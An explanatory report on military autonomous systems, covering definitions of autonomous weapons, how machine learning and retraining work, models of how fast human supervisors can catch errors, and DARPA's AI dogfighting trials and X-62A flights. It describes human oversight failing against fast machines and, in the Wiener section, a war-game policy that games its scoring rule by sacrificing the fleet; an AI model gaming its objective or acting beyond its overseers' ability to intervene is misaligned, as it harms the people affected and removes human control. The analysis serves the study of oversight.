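# Learning and machine-speed decisions in military autonomous systems

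## What a learning machine is and what counts as its decision

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones. Pilots chose the groups of targets on their screens, but a drone that lost its radio link could still correct its course, pick out and rank targets with onboard image software, and detonate on impact, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. After the link was lost, the software made any remaining choices.

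Military autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, for at least part of a task, without a person steering each step. Simple ones, such as naval mines, are old. But now much of the software learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand, and some of it acts faster than a person can follow. Both changes affect how much control people keep over the use of force. Arguments about that control often go wrong early because people mean different things by "autonomous", by "learning" and by a machine's "decision".

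### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It adds that after a person switches the weapon on, sensor readings trigger an attack when they match a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of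 military vehicle. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where, because the vehicle or the victim sets off the strike.

Whether the operator or the software chose a target depends largely on what "select" means. Under the Pentagon's reading, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is only a type of target. An operator who sends a drone against one column on a road has therefore selected the target, while one who sends it to attack any tank of a given model in a valley has left the selection to the software. Governments discussing these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have reached a similar position. In its *Rolling text* (2025), their expert group provisionally agreed on the wording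 "identify, select, and engage", which adds "identify" to the American definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that this wording still covers a system that chooses objects within a class of targets. The American text is less clear about a hypothetical case described in Just Security, in which a swarm of drones is launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the original order allows the swarm to hunt them one by one.

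In remote control, a person away from the vehicle uses a radio or cable link to steer it and, if it carries weapons, to pick the target and fire. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of an autonomous weapon, along with weapons whose only autonomy is in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already chosen.

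None of this requires learning. The ICRC counts mines and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles as autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since about 1990, follows simple tracking rules, yet it arguably meets the American definition too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports the complaint that this definition is so broad that it may cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The complaint fits the definition's wording better than the directive as a whole, which exempts mines and treats many homing missiles as semi-autonomous. But the paper's main point stands, which is that the definition groups together systems that can fail in quite different ways, such as a radar-homing drone built on fixed rules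 and a drone with a trained image recogniser. The paper instead proposes a category of systems that need machine learning to function and that help to direct lethal force, whether or not a person approves the result. This would include some decision-support software.

### How a machine learns

A machine-learning model is a calculation with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. An object recogniser for a drone's camera, for example, takes in a picture as a grid of brightness values and outputs a probability for each label the engineers have provided, such as truck, tank or bus. Before training, the adjustable numbers are arbitrary, so the probabilities are too.

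Training needs examples and a score. The examples, or training data, are thousands of pictures that people have labelled. A common score is a penalty equal to −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the picture shows a truck and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.3, the penalty is about 1.20. At 0.4 it falls to 0.92, and at certainty it reaches zero. For each adjustable number *w*, the training software works out how the average penalty *L* would change if *w* moved slightly, then shifts *w* a small step in the direction that lowers it:

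*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the penalty stops falling and the engineers stop the process. The trained model then calculates probabilities from a picture in a fraction of a second, with no further adjustment.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, adjusts the numbers to favour actions that earn a higher score, so it does not need a label for every example. With either method, nobody has written down what a truck looks like or what a good turn is. That knowledge is stored in the numbers, which are hard to interpret, and it is limited to what the training covered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

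Three arrangements determine whether the numbers can still change after the machine enters service. Suppose engineers finish training the truck recogniser on summer photographs in June and load it onto a fleet of drones.

Under **offline learning**, training has ended and the numbers no longer change, so the same picture gets the same answer in December as in June. But the recogniser makes more mistakes in December, because there is snow on the ground and drivers have hung nets over their trucks. The "drift" after deployment that worries Simmons-Edler and colleagues can thus affect a machine that stopped learning months ago.

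**Retraining** is the usual remedy. The drones bring back video, people label the netted trucks, and engineers train a second version, test it and load it onto the fleet as an update. Each version does not change during flight. The improvement depends on an organisation, including who collects the footage, how well they label it, and how many days the update takes to reach the front.

With **in-situ learning**, also called online learning, the numbers keep changing during operation. The recogniser might identify a truck on a clear road with high probability, follow it into the snow and under a net, and treat the later frames as new examples of "truck". No person checks those labels. If the vehicle was actually a bus, the software has trained on its own error and will tend to repeat it. Two drones that were identical in the morning may classify the same picture differently by evening. Their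 purpose is still to find trucks, but neither is quite the version that the testers examined, which is why in-situ learning poses a problem of its own for legal review.

When officials or manufacturers say a military machine "improves with experience", they usually mean that it is retrained and receives the result as a software update. The Pentagon's requirements are written for reprogramming by people outside the weapon. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and, for weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. In the open literature, weapons that learn while in use are still largely a prospect.

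### The steps of an engagement

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends in an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call this sequence a "kill chain". With a check of the result added, the chain has five steps (find, identify, decide, act and assess), and software can take over any of them.

| Step | What happens | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
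| Find | Something stands out from the background | Scan video, radar or sonar without pause |
| Identify | The object gets a label | Return "truck, 0.93" |
| Decide | Someone or something settles whether to attack it | Compare the label and probability with preset conditions |
| Act | The weapon fires or flies at the target | Time the shot, steer, home in |
| Assess | The result becomes known | Compare images from before and after |

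Software can do most of this work without making a weapon autonomous under the US definition. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets it engages.

The "decide" row is hard to fill in because the machine may do very little at that step. If the recogniser returns 0.93 and a line of code permits attack above 0.90, the comparison takes almost no time. People have already chosen the class of target, set the threshold, marked out the area and launched the weapon. On the ICRC's account, the decision to carry out the attack is therefore always a human one, although some proponents of autonomous weapons speak of the system making a "decision". *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, an advocacy group named after the treaty provision on reviewing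 new weapons, similarly describes a human decision that sensors, classifying algorithms and actuators carry out, with no person evaluating the sensor data before the force lands.

This is sound as a statement about responsibility, and it stops anyone from blaming the software. But it leaves out that no person decided, before or after launch, which vehicle the weapon would hit or when. In a technical sense, a machine's decision is the output that determines something like this when no person has. "Decision" here implies no intention or blame.

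Learning widens the gap. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and treats it as a basis for operators' understanding of what the system can do. An operator can read a profile that engineers wrote by hand, such as a band of radar frequencies. When a trained recogniser supplies the profile, part of it is encoded in learned numerical parameters that no operator can interpret. An update may change the profile between missions, and in-situ learning could change it between launch and strike.

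The steps also form a cycle, since the assessment of one attack feeds the search for the next target. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned military theorist, described combat as a cycle in briefings from the 1970s onwards. In his loop, each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and the action changes the situation that both sides must then observe. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed in the light of training and experience. The side that completes the loop faster acts on current information, while its opponent responds to a situation that has already changed. Advocates of fast machines often cite the loop for its emphasis on speed. Boyd also put great weight on orientation, which a trained recogniser partly takes over, and speed is no advantage if the recogniser mistakes a bus for a truck.

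### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's place in this cycle. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, *on the loop* if they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if they cannot intervene in time. Just Security roughly matches the first term to the Pentagon directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

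Whether an operator can intervene in time depends on the decision window, which is the time between when a choice arises and when it can no longer be changed. If the window is half a second, an operator with an abort button is in practice out of the loop, even if the manual says they are on it. The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon likewise requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

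The hardware alone also does not determine whether a person is in the loop or on it. The Altius drones of Anduril, an American defence company, can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Under the American definitions, a machine may be both autonomous and semi-autonomous, because an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets and a semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended" to engage only those an operator has selected.

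The place where the decision is made can also shift in mid-flight, as it did over the Russian airfields whenever a drone lost its link. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses communications must not go on to select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The policy section of the 2023 version has no such sentence. If a weapon cannot complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, the 2023 version requires it to break off or request further input, which a drone cannot do without a link.

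In October 2025 the ICRC found that human operators still supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and that armed forces generally used them only against military objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. It also found that these limits were coming under pressure.

### Why dangerous missions attract such machines

Missile defence has the shortest decision windows. If a ship's radar first detects a missile skimming the waves at 27 kilometres, roughly where it comes over the horizon, the missile arrives in ninety seconds at 300 metres a second, or in thirty at three times that speed. Several missiles at once also divide the crew's attention. Tanks with active protection systems, which shoot down incoming rockets, have even less time. A rocket fired from 300 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in one second, too soon for any crew to work through five steps.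 The Pentagon therefore exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, provided they target objects and not people.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap one-way attack drone, normally needs an operator and a radio connection, which Ukrainian jammers can attack (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, 2026). A version that steers by onboard software has no such connection to jam. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Until recently, according to dev.ua, both armies used AI mainly for the "last mile", in which a pilot picks the target and an algorithm finishes the flight if the signal drops. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise treats flight without a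 constant human link as fairly common in Ukraine, and full authority to select and strike targets as new.

Mine hunting at sea is slower work, and navies use robots for it to protect crews. A crewed minehunter has to approach mines that could sink it, and a robot can go in its place. Radio fades within metres in seawater and sound carries data slowly, so a robot on a long survey must sort most sonar echoes by itself, telling mines from rocks, wrecks and scrap. Many of these robots are unarmed and only report what they find, so they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system and outside the American directive, which does not cover unarmed vehicles. They still depend heavily on learning. A recogniser trained on sonar images of smooth sand may do badly over rock or weed, and the navy then has to collect new images and retrain it.

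## The theoretical case that learning and speed weaken human control

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people could lose control of machines that learn and act quickly. His argument applies even to machines that are no cleverer than people, provided they are faster at some task, as many military machines already are.

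### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief, common at the time, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was an IBM program that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program gives each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move, a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. The learning version stopped from time to time to work out from its record of past games which weights best matched the games won, then continued with those weights. Its makers still chose the features, but after 10 to 20 hours the program could beat the person who had written it, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

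Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he doubted that they would do so in less time than the machine takes to act. Criticism of a fast machine can be correct but come after the damage, just as a driver can see a wall too late to avoid hitting it.

An off switch does not solve this, because the operator has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the machines at any time during those months. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise requires that overseers understand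 the situation correctly, in addition to having the authority to intervene and an intervention that is still available.

Wiener expected that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war, but he saw that they could not learn this from experience. Fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change before enough data had built up. The machines would therefore have to train on war games, as staff officers do. A game needs a rule for who wins, and training makes the machine better at satisfying that rule, even if the rule leaves out something important. Suppose a naval game awards ten points for each enemy ship sunk and deducts five for each ship lost. A policy that sacrifices the whole fleet to sink slightly more than half as many enemy ships finishes ahead, with nothing left to defend the coast.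 Wiener called this a "nominal victory on points" and thought it could cost a country its survival. People can correct a bad rule when they see its effects if they can interrupt the machine, but when the action is too fast to interrupt and cannot be undone, the rule has to be right at the start.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them. He still disagreed with Wiener in 1981, when a letter accompanying his comments on Wiener's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

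Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will of its own, which Samuel rightly denied. The machine that throws away the fleet follows its programmer's rule exactly. Samuel's reply also doesn't solve the timing problem, because a programmer's mistake can do damage before anyone notices it. The main weakness in Wiener's argument is that he showed how criticism could come too late but not how often it would.

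### Racing the decision window

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge found the same difficulty in chemical plants and on flight decks. She observed that engineers install a computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow each decision in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

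Even that judgement takes time, and the nuclear industry has a way of calculating whether there is enough. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, breaks an operator's task into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding and acting, with coordination between teams as an extra step where it applies. It then estimates the probability that the time required equals or exceeds the time available. For a person supervising a weapon, with the deciding counted as part of understanding, oversight works only if

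*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *W*

where *W* is the decision window.

When an air-defence system labels a radar contact as an incoming missile and prepares to fire, its supervisor must stop it if the contact is really a friendly aircraft. A contact first detected 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds if it approaches at 300 metres a second, and in 15 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. The supervisor has less time than that to decide, because the interceptor also needs time to fly. If it must launch 10 seconds before impact, the supervisor has 40 seconds in the first case and 5 in the second.

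Review times vary from case to case. A simple way to represent this is an exponential distribution, in which many reviews end quickly and a few drag on. With a mean of 30 seconds, half of all reviews finish within about 21 seconds, and the share of errors that the supervisor catches in time is

share caught = 1 − e^(−*W*/30)

The share is about 28% for a 10-second window and about 86% for a 60-second window. For the two missile cases above, it is 81% at 50 seconds and 39% at 15 seconds.

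An average would have hidden much of this. An average review of 30 seconds fits within a 50-second window, yet about one review in five finishes too late. PNNL (2024), an American national laboratory, similarly criticizes single-number estimates in nuclear safety because they can mask differences between crews and conditions. Variation in the window's length also lowers the share caught. If half the windows last 10 seconds and half last 110, the average is still 60, but the share caught drops from 86% to about 63%.

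The model makes several assumptions, most of them generous to the supervisor:

- The supervisor is free, and is watching when the window opens.
- Every review that finishes in time finds the error, and the stop command works at once.
- Time pressure does not change how fast or how well the supervisor thinks.
- Some reviews take almost no time. If instead every review needs at least 5 seconds and the mean stays at 30, the 10-second share falls to 18%, while the 60-second share rises slightly to 89%.

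The NRC treats mistakes of judgement and lack of time separately, then combines them. If the supervisor would misjudge one case in ten even with unlimited time, the 60-second share falls from 86% to 78%. The 30-second mean is only an illustration, and a realistic figure would have to come from experiments with real supervisors.

If a review is unfinished when the window closes, a weapon with a person in the loop holds its fire, while one with a person on the loop fires (levels 5 and 6 on a well-known scale of automation that SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, reproduces). With a 10-second window and a 30-second mean review time, 72% of reviews are unfinished in either case. Holding fire may let a real missile through, and firing may mean attacking a friendly aircraft. A longer window would help in both cases, but changing the default would only reduce one error by increasing the other.

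### One supervisor and many cases

A supervisor who has many cases to review, rather than one, may run out of time. At 30 seconds each, they can review at most 120 cases an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with human review of AI output, states the general condition that the number of cases multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewer time available.

At 150 cases an hour, the supervisor has 4,500 seconds of work for every 3,600 seconds available. After the first hour, 30 cases are left over, and a new case waits about 15 minutes for review. After two hours, the wait is about half an hour. Even a diligent supervisor can clear the backlog only by spending less time on each case.

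Queues also form well below the limit, because cases arrive in bunches. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies standard queueing theory to people who must approve the actions of office software. The figures below come from applying the same theory to a single supervisor, with random arrivals and, as above, exponentially distributed review times averaging 30 seconds. They assume that the supervisor takes cases in order, including those whose windows have already closed.

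| Cases an hour | Seconds of work an hour | Average time from arrival to end of review | Caught in a 10-second window | Caught in a 60-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated case | 30 | 30 s | 28% | 86% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 60 s | 15% | 63% |
| 90 | 2,700 | 120 s | 8% | 39% |
| 108 | 3,240 | 300 s | 3% | 18% |
| 120 or more | 3,600 or more | Keeps growing | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

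At 60 cases an hour, the supervisor's chance of catching an error within a minute has already fallen from 86% to 63%. The supervisor is still idle half the time, so a manager might see room for more work.

*Queue & AI* (2026) shows mathematically that AI assistance can cut the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait, because the wait also depends on how much review times vary. Suppose software lets a supervisor clear nine cases in ten in 5 seconds each, but the tenth takes 200 seconds. The average review falls from 30 seconds to 24.5. But if 60 cases arrive an hour, the average wait before a review begins rises from 30 seconds to about 57, because each hard case delays all the cases queued behind it.

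People under this pressure may also lower their standards, which keeps the queue short and makes the problem harder to see. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid. Patent review is very different from air defence, but the research shows that reviewers can keep up with their workload by checking each case less thoroughly.

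### What retraining does to the supervisor's picture

Speed leaves the supervisor less time to assess a recommendation, and learning increases the time they need, mostly for understanding it. An experienced supervisor saves time by knowing where the system tends to make mistakes. If they know, for instance, that the recogniser is reliable on open roads but poor at the edge of woodland, they can check only the woodland cases carefully. But that knowledge applies to one version of the software, and retraining can make it wrong overnight.

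Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with online workers who sorted 150 objects with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so a worker who accepted everything could expect to earn nothing. Workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares, and work those out themselves. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the better version made errors on kinds of object that the old one had handled correctly, workers had to learn its weak spots again, and their teams did worse than teams that had received no update.

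Ordinary retraining easily produces such changes. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The new versions were more accurate overall, but they kept only between 40% and 76% of the old versions' correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training preserved more of those answers, with little loss of accuracy up to a point. A military developer could use the same method, though it would have to accept some loss of accuracy to keep a supervisor's existing knowledge useful.

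In the window model, suppose an update raises the average review time from 30 seconds to 45 while the supervisor relearns the system. The share of errors caught within 60 seconds falls from 86% to 74%, and the share caught within 10 seconds falls from 28% to 20%. The effect on workload is worse, because the supervisor can now handle only 80 cases an hour, so a load of 90, which was heavy but manageable before the update, produces a growing backlog.

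These losses should fade with practice. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that team performance eventually returns to its earlier level, but warns that recovery takes longer when users cannot see what an update has changed. The workers in the sorting game learned the right answer after every object, whereas a weapon's supervisor may wait days for a damage assessment or never get one. If each update arrives before supervisors have learned the previous one, their knowledge never catches up, and under in-situ learning there may be no fixed version to learn.

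Some supervisors will not slow down at all. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. A supervisor with this automation bias looks quick and confident, and under the window model, the review would count as finished in time. A short review time alone is therefore poor evidence of control.

### Limits set in advance

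The most practical reply to these arguments is that a commander can exercise control before launch by restricting the weapon to an area, a length of time and a type of target. The commander may have hours to make these choices, and the machine can check its clock and position as fast as it does anything else. Besanson recommends the equivalent for office software, where designers should add reviewers, block a class of action outright, or refuse it by default if a human answer would come too late for the action to be undone.

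How well a limit works depends on whether the machine can measure it. Besanson ran simulations in which software agents placed purchase orders. No agent broke a hard limit when the checks were exact, but breaches increased as the checks made more errors. A time limit on a weapon resembles the exact check, and so does an area limit as long as navigation works. A rule that the weapon may attack only "military trucks" resembles the error-prone check, because the weapon's recogniser has to apply it and may misidentify targets.

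Limits on area and time reduce how many buses a weapon encounters, but not the chance that it mistakes each one for a military truck. Suppose 20 buses an hour cross the permitted area, the recogniser mistakes one bus in a hundred for a military truck, and the weapon attacks whenever it makes that mistake. In a two-hour patrol, the expected number of attacks on buses is 20 × 2 × 0.01, or 0.4. Cutting the patrol to 15 minutes reduces that to 0.05. If snow then raises the error rate to one in ten, the expected number for the short patrol rises to 0.5, higher than for the original two-hour patrol.

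A commander who sets limits in advance also has to anticipate what will happen afterwards, which is the même problem Wiener raised about the war game. A road that carried only military traffic at noon may carry evacuees an hour later, and a weapon without a radio link cannot receive an order to cancel the attack. Advance limits can replace a live veto fairly well over open sea, for a short time, against distinctive objects. In a town, much more depends on whether the recogniser identifies targets correctly.

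### More time, or less hurry

Fast machines can also give people more time for judgement. In the 50-second missile case, suppose a crew needs 20 seconds to detect and track the contact by hand. That leaves 30 seconds for judgement, enough to catch 63% of errors in the window model. If software does the tracking in 2 seconds, the crew has 48 seconds and catches 80%. In the 15-second case, manual tracking would use up the whole window, while the software leaves 13 seconds, enough to catch about 35%. For a single contact, the machine's speed therefore improves human control.

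The benefit lasts only if people get to use the time that automation saves. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief points out that AI can shrink observation and orientation to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. Its author sees that human step as a disadvantage against an opponent who has removed it, so the saved time may go into firing sooner. Better sensors also find more contacts. If they raise the load from 60 cases an hour to 90, the share caught within a minute falls from 63% to 39%, according to the table. Bainbridge noted that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A crew that no longer does the tracking may have more time to judge a situation but understand it less well.

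Many military decisions are not urgent. The Cipher Brief article calls for faster machines but would still have people make most decisions in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel. If a reviewer has an hour to do a 30-second review of a plan, the window model predicts that almost no errors will be missed for lack of time. But a headquarters with one reviewer that receives 150 proposals an hour, each needing 30 seconds, falls behind even if none of them is urgent. It can keep up only with fewer proposals, more reviewers or shorter reviews, and real approval rates can show which of these an armed force has chosen.

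Where delay does little harm, designers can also slow the machine down. Bainbridge thought that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate the operators can follow, even if this is less efficient. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding delay, pausing low-priority software or bringing in more reviewers whenever reviewers have more than they can handle. It would let software deal with low-risk actions that can be undone and save human attention for other actions, which include the use of lethal force.

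*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. ARI bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, who need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the road. The proposal would allow waivers and exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. If a review takes 30 seconds on average, five seconds is enough to catch only 15% of errors. Catching half in that time would require an average review of about seven seconds, which might be long enough to notice that a contact is moving away but hardly long enough to question how the software identified it. ARI presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders can extend, and by these figures they would usually need to.

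None of these replies helps much with an action that is urgent, irreversible and hard to describe in advance. Bainbridge considered the same combination in industrial plants, where some failures unfold within seconds. She argued that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense, and should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

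## Simulator and flight experiments with machines that learn to manoeuvre

A dogfight, or close-range fight between two aircraft, leaves the pilot no time to consult anyone. Since 2019, researchers have used dogfights to test whether software can learn to manoeuvre by trial and error, first in simulators and then in a real jet. Others have run similar tests with racing drones, which drew less press coverage but produced better published data.

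### What the software observes, controls and scores

The best-documented dogfighting program is the one Lockheed Martin entered in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held in 2019 and 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. The contest's simulator gave the program the exact position, speed and attitude (the direction in which an aircraft points and tilts) of both aircraft, along with details such as its own fuel load, all without sensor error. The program set the main controls of a simulated F-16 fighter (the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle) 50 times per simulated second.

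An aircraft lost "health" whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, without the opponent having to pull a trigger. It lost more health at short range. An aircraft lost the fight if its health ran out or if it flew below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

A rule that turns observations into control settings is called a policy. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

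*J*(*π*) = E<sub>*π*</sub> [ Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *r*<sub>*t*</sub> ], summed from *t* = 0 to *T*

- *π* is the policy, which here means the adjustable numbers of a neural network.
- *t* counts the steps, and *T* is the last one. A full 300-second fight has 15,000 steps.
- *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, such as points for damage done minus points for damage taken.
- *γ*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
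- E<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over all the fights the policy might get into, since opponents and starting positions vary.
- *J* is the resulting score, which training tries to raise.

Lockheed's team set the discount factor *γ* to 0.99, which discounts future points steeply at 50 steps a second. A point earned one second from now counts for 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61 of a point earned at once, and a point five seconds away counts for 0.08. Three separately trained policies could fly the aircraft. One manoeuvred for a safe position behind the opponent, and the other two took shots with more or less caution. A second layer, which gave more weight to later points, was a fourth policy that chose among these three ten times a second. Five seconds is 50 steps for that policy, so a point five seconds away still counts for 0.61.

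### How practice changes the policy

An untrained policy moves the controls more or less at random and soon crashes. To improve it, Lockheed's team used a second network, known as a critic, which predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. Suppose the critic predicts 0.50 points for a hard left turn. The program makes the turn, earns 0.02 points on that step and reaches a position that the critic values at 0.60. A better estimate for the turn is then 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.61. Training moves the critic's prediction towards that figure and makes the policy slightly more likely to turn left in similar positions. (The team also added a bonus for varied actions, so that the program kept exploring.)

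An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into the narrow cone, so it rarely earns any points to learn from. Designers can add points for useful intermediate behaviour, such as aiming the nose towards the opponent (reward shaping), or start with easy tasks and make them harder (curriculum learning).

The choice of opponents also affects what the software learns. In self-play, it practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and ran the contest, trained its own programs this way. The laboratory kept a library of frozen older versions. The newest version fought them until it won often enough, then the laboratory added a copy of it to the library and continued training against the larger set. The program faced stronger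 opponents more often but still met weaker ones, because a program that meets only one kind of opponent can become very good at beating that kind and nothing else.

Lockheed's team trained its program through self-play and against thirty other opponents, favouring those that still gave the program trouble. Training one of the flying policies took up to a month. In 300 test fights against three fixed opponents, the first version of the layered program won 157 and lost 105, while the version the team entered in the final won 191 and lost 57. Between versions, the engineers also changed the scores, the starting positions and the set of policies available to the selector, so the gain did not come from practice alone.

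The number of fights has since grown. In its promotional case study *Autonomy for the World*, the American defence company Shield AI puts it at millions of simulated dogfights a day. All this practice takes place before the software goes into an aircraft, so it is offline learning.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA picked eight teams for the trials, from large contractors to a four-person firm. They first fought the laboratory's programs, in November 2019 and January 2020, and then each other in May. The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the last day Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 and then faced a human.

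The pilot, known by his call sign "Banger", belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He wore a virtual-reality headset, and both he and the software had only a simulated gun. The five fights started from neutral positions at different altitudes.

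The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that Heron's program won all five rounds and that the pilot never fired a shot. He lasted longer in each round. The contest rules did not let the software learn during the fights, so only he improved during the match. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's runner-up also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0.

Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. If the fights were independent, five wins out of five would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true win rate of about 55%. The pilot never got a shot, which is stronger evidence than the score because bad luck does not explain it.

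The bigger reservation is that the software had "perfect state information", which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. A real pilot has to find the opponent by eye or radar and estimate its speed and heading, often with errors. The laboratory tried to be fair by showing Banger matching information on his display, but he had to read it from gauges and symbols while flying, whereas the program received every number at each step. The programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the software had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment". He said more bluntly that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", in remarks reported by The Next Web (2020).

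### The X-62A flights

The trials were a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, or ACE, which put such software into a real aircraft. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022 EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew their programs on it. The opponents and the weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that there were no major problems, but that the aircraft did not always behave as it had in the simulator.

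DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first test of its kind. The test began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

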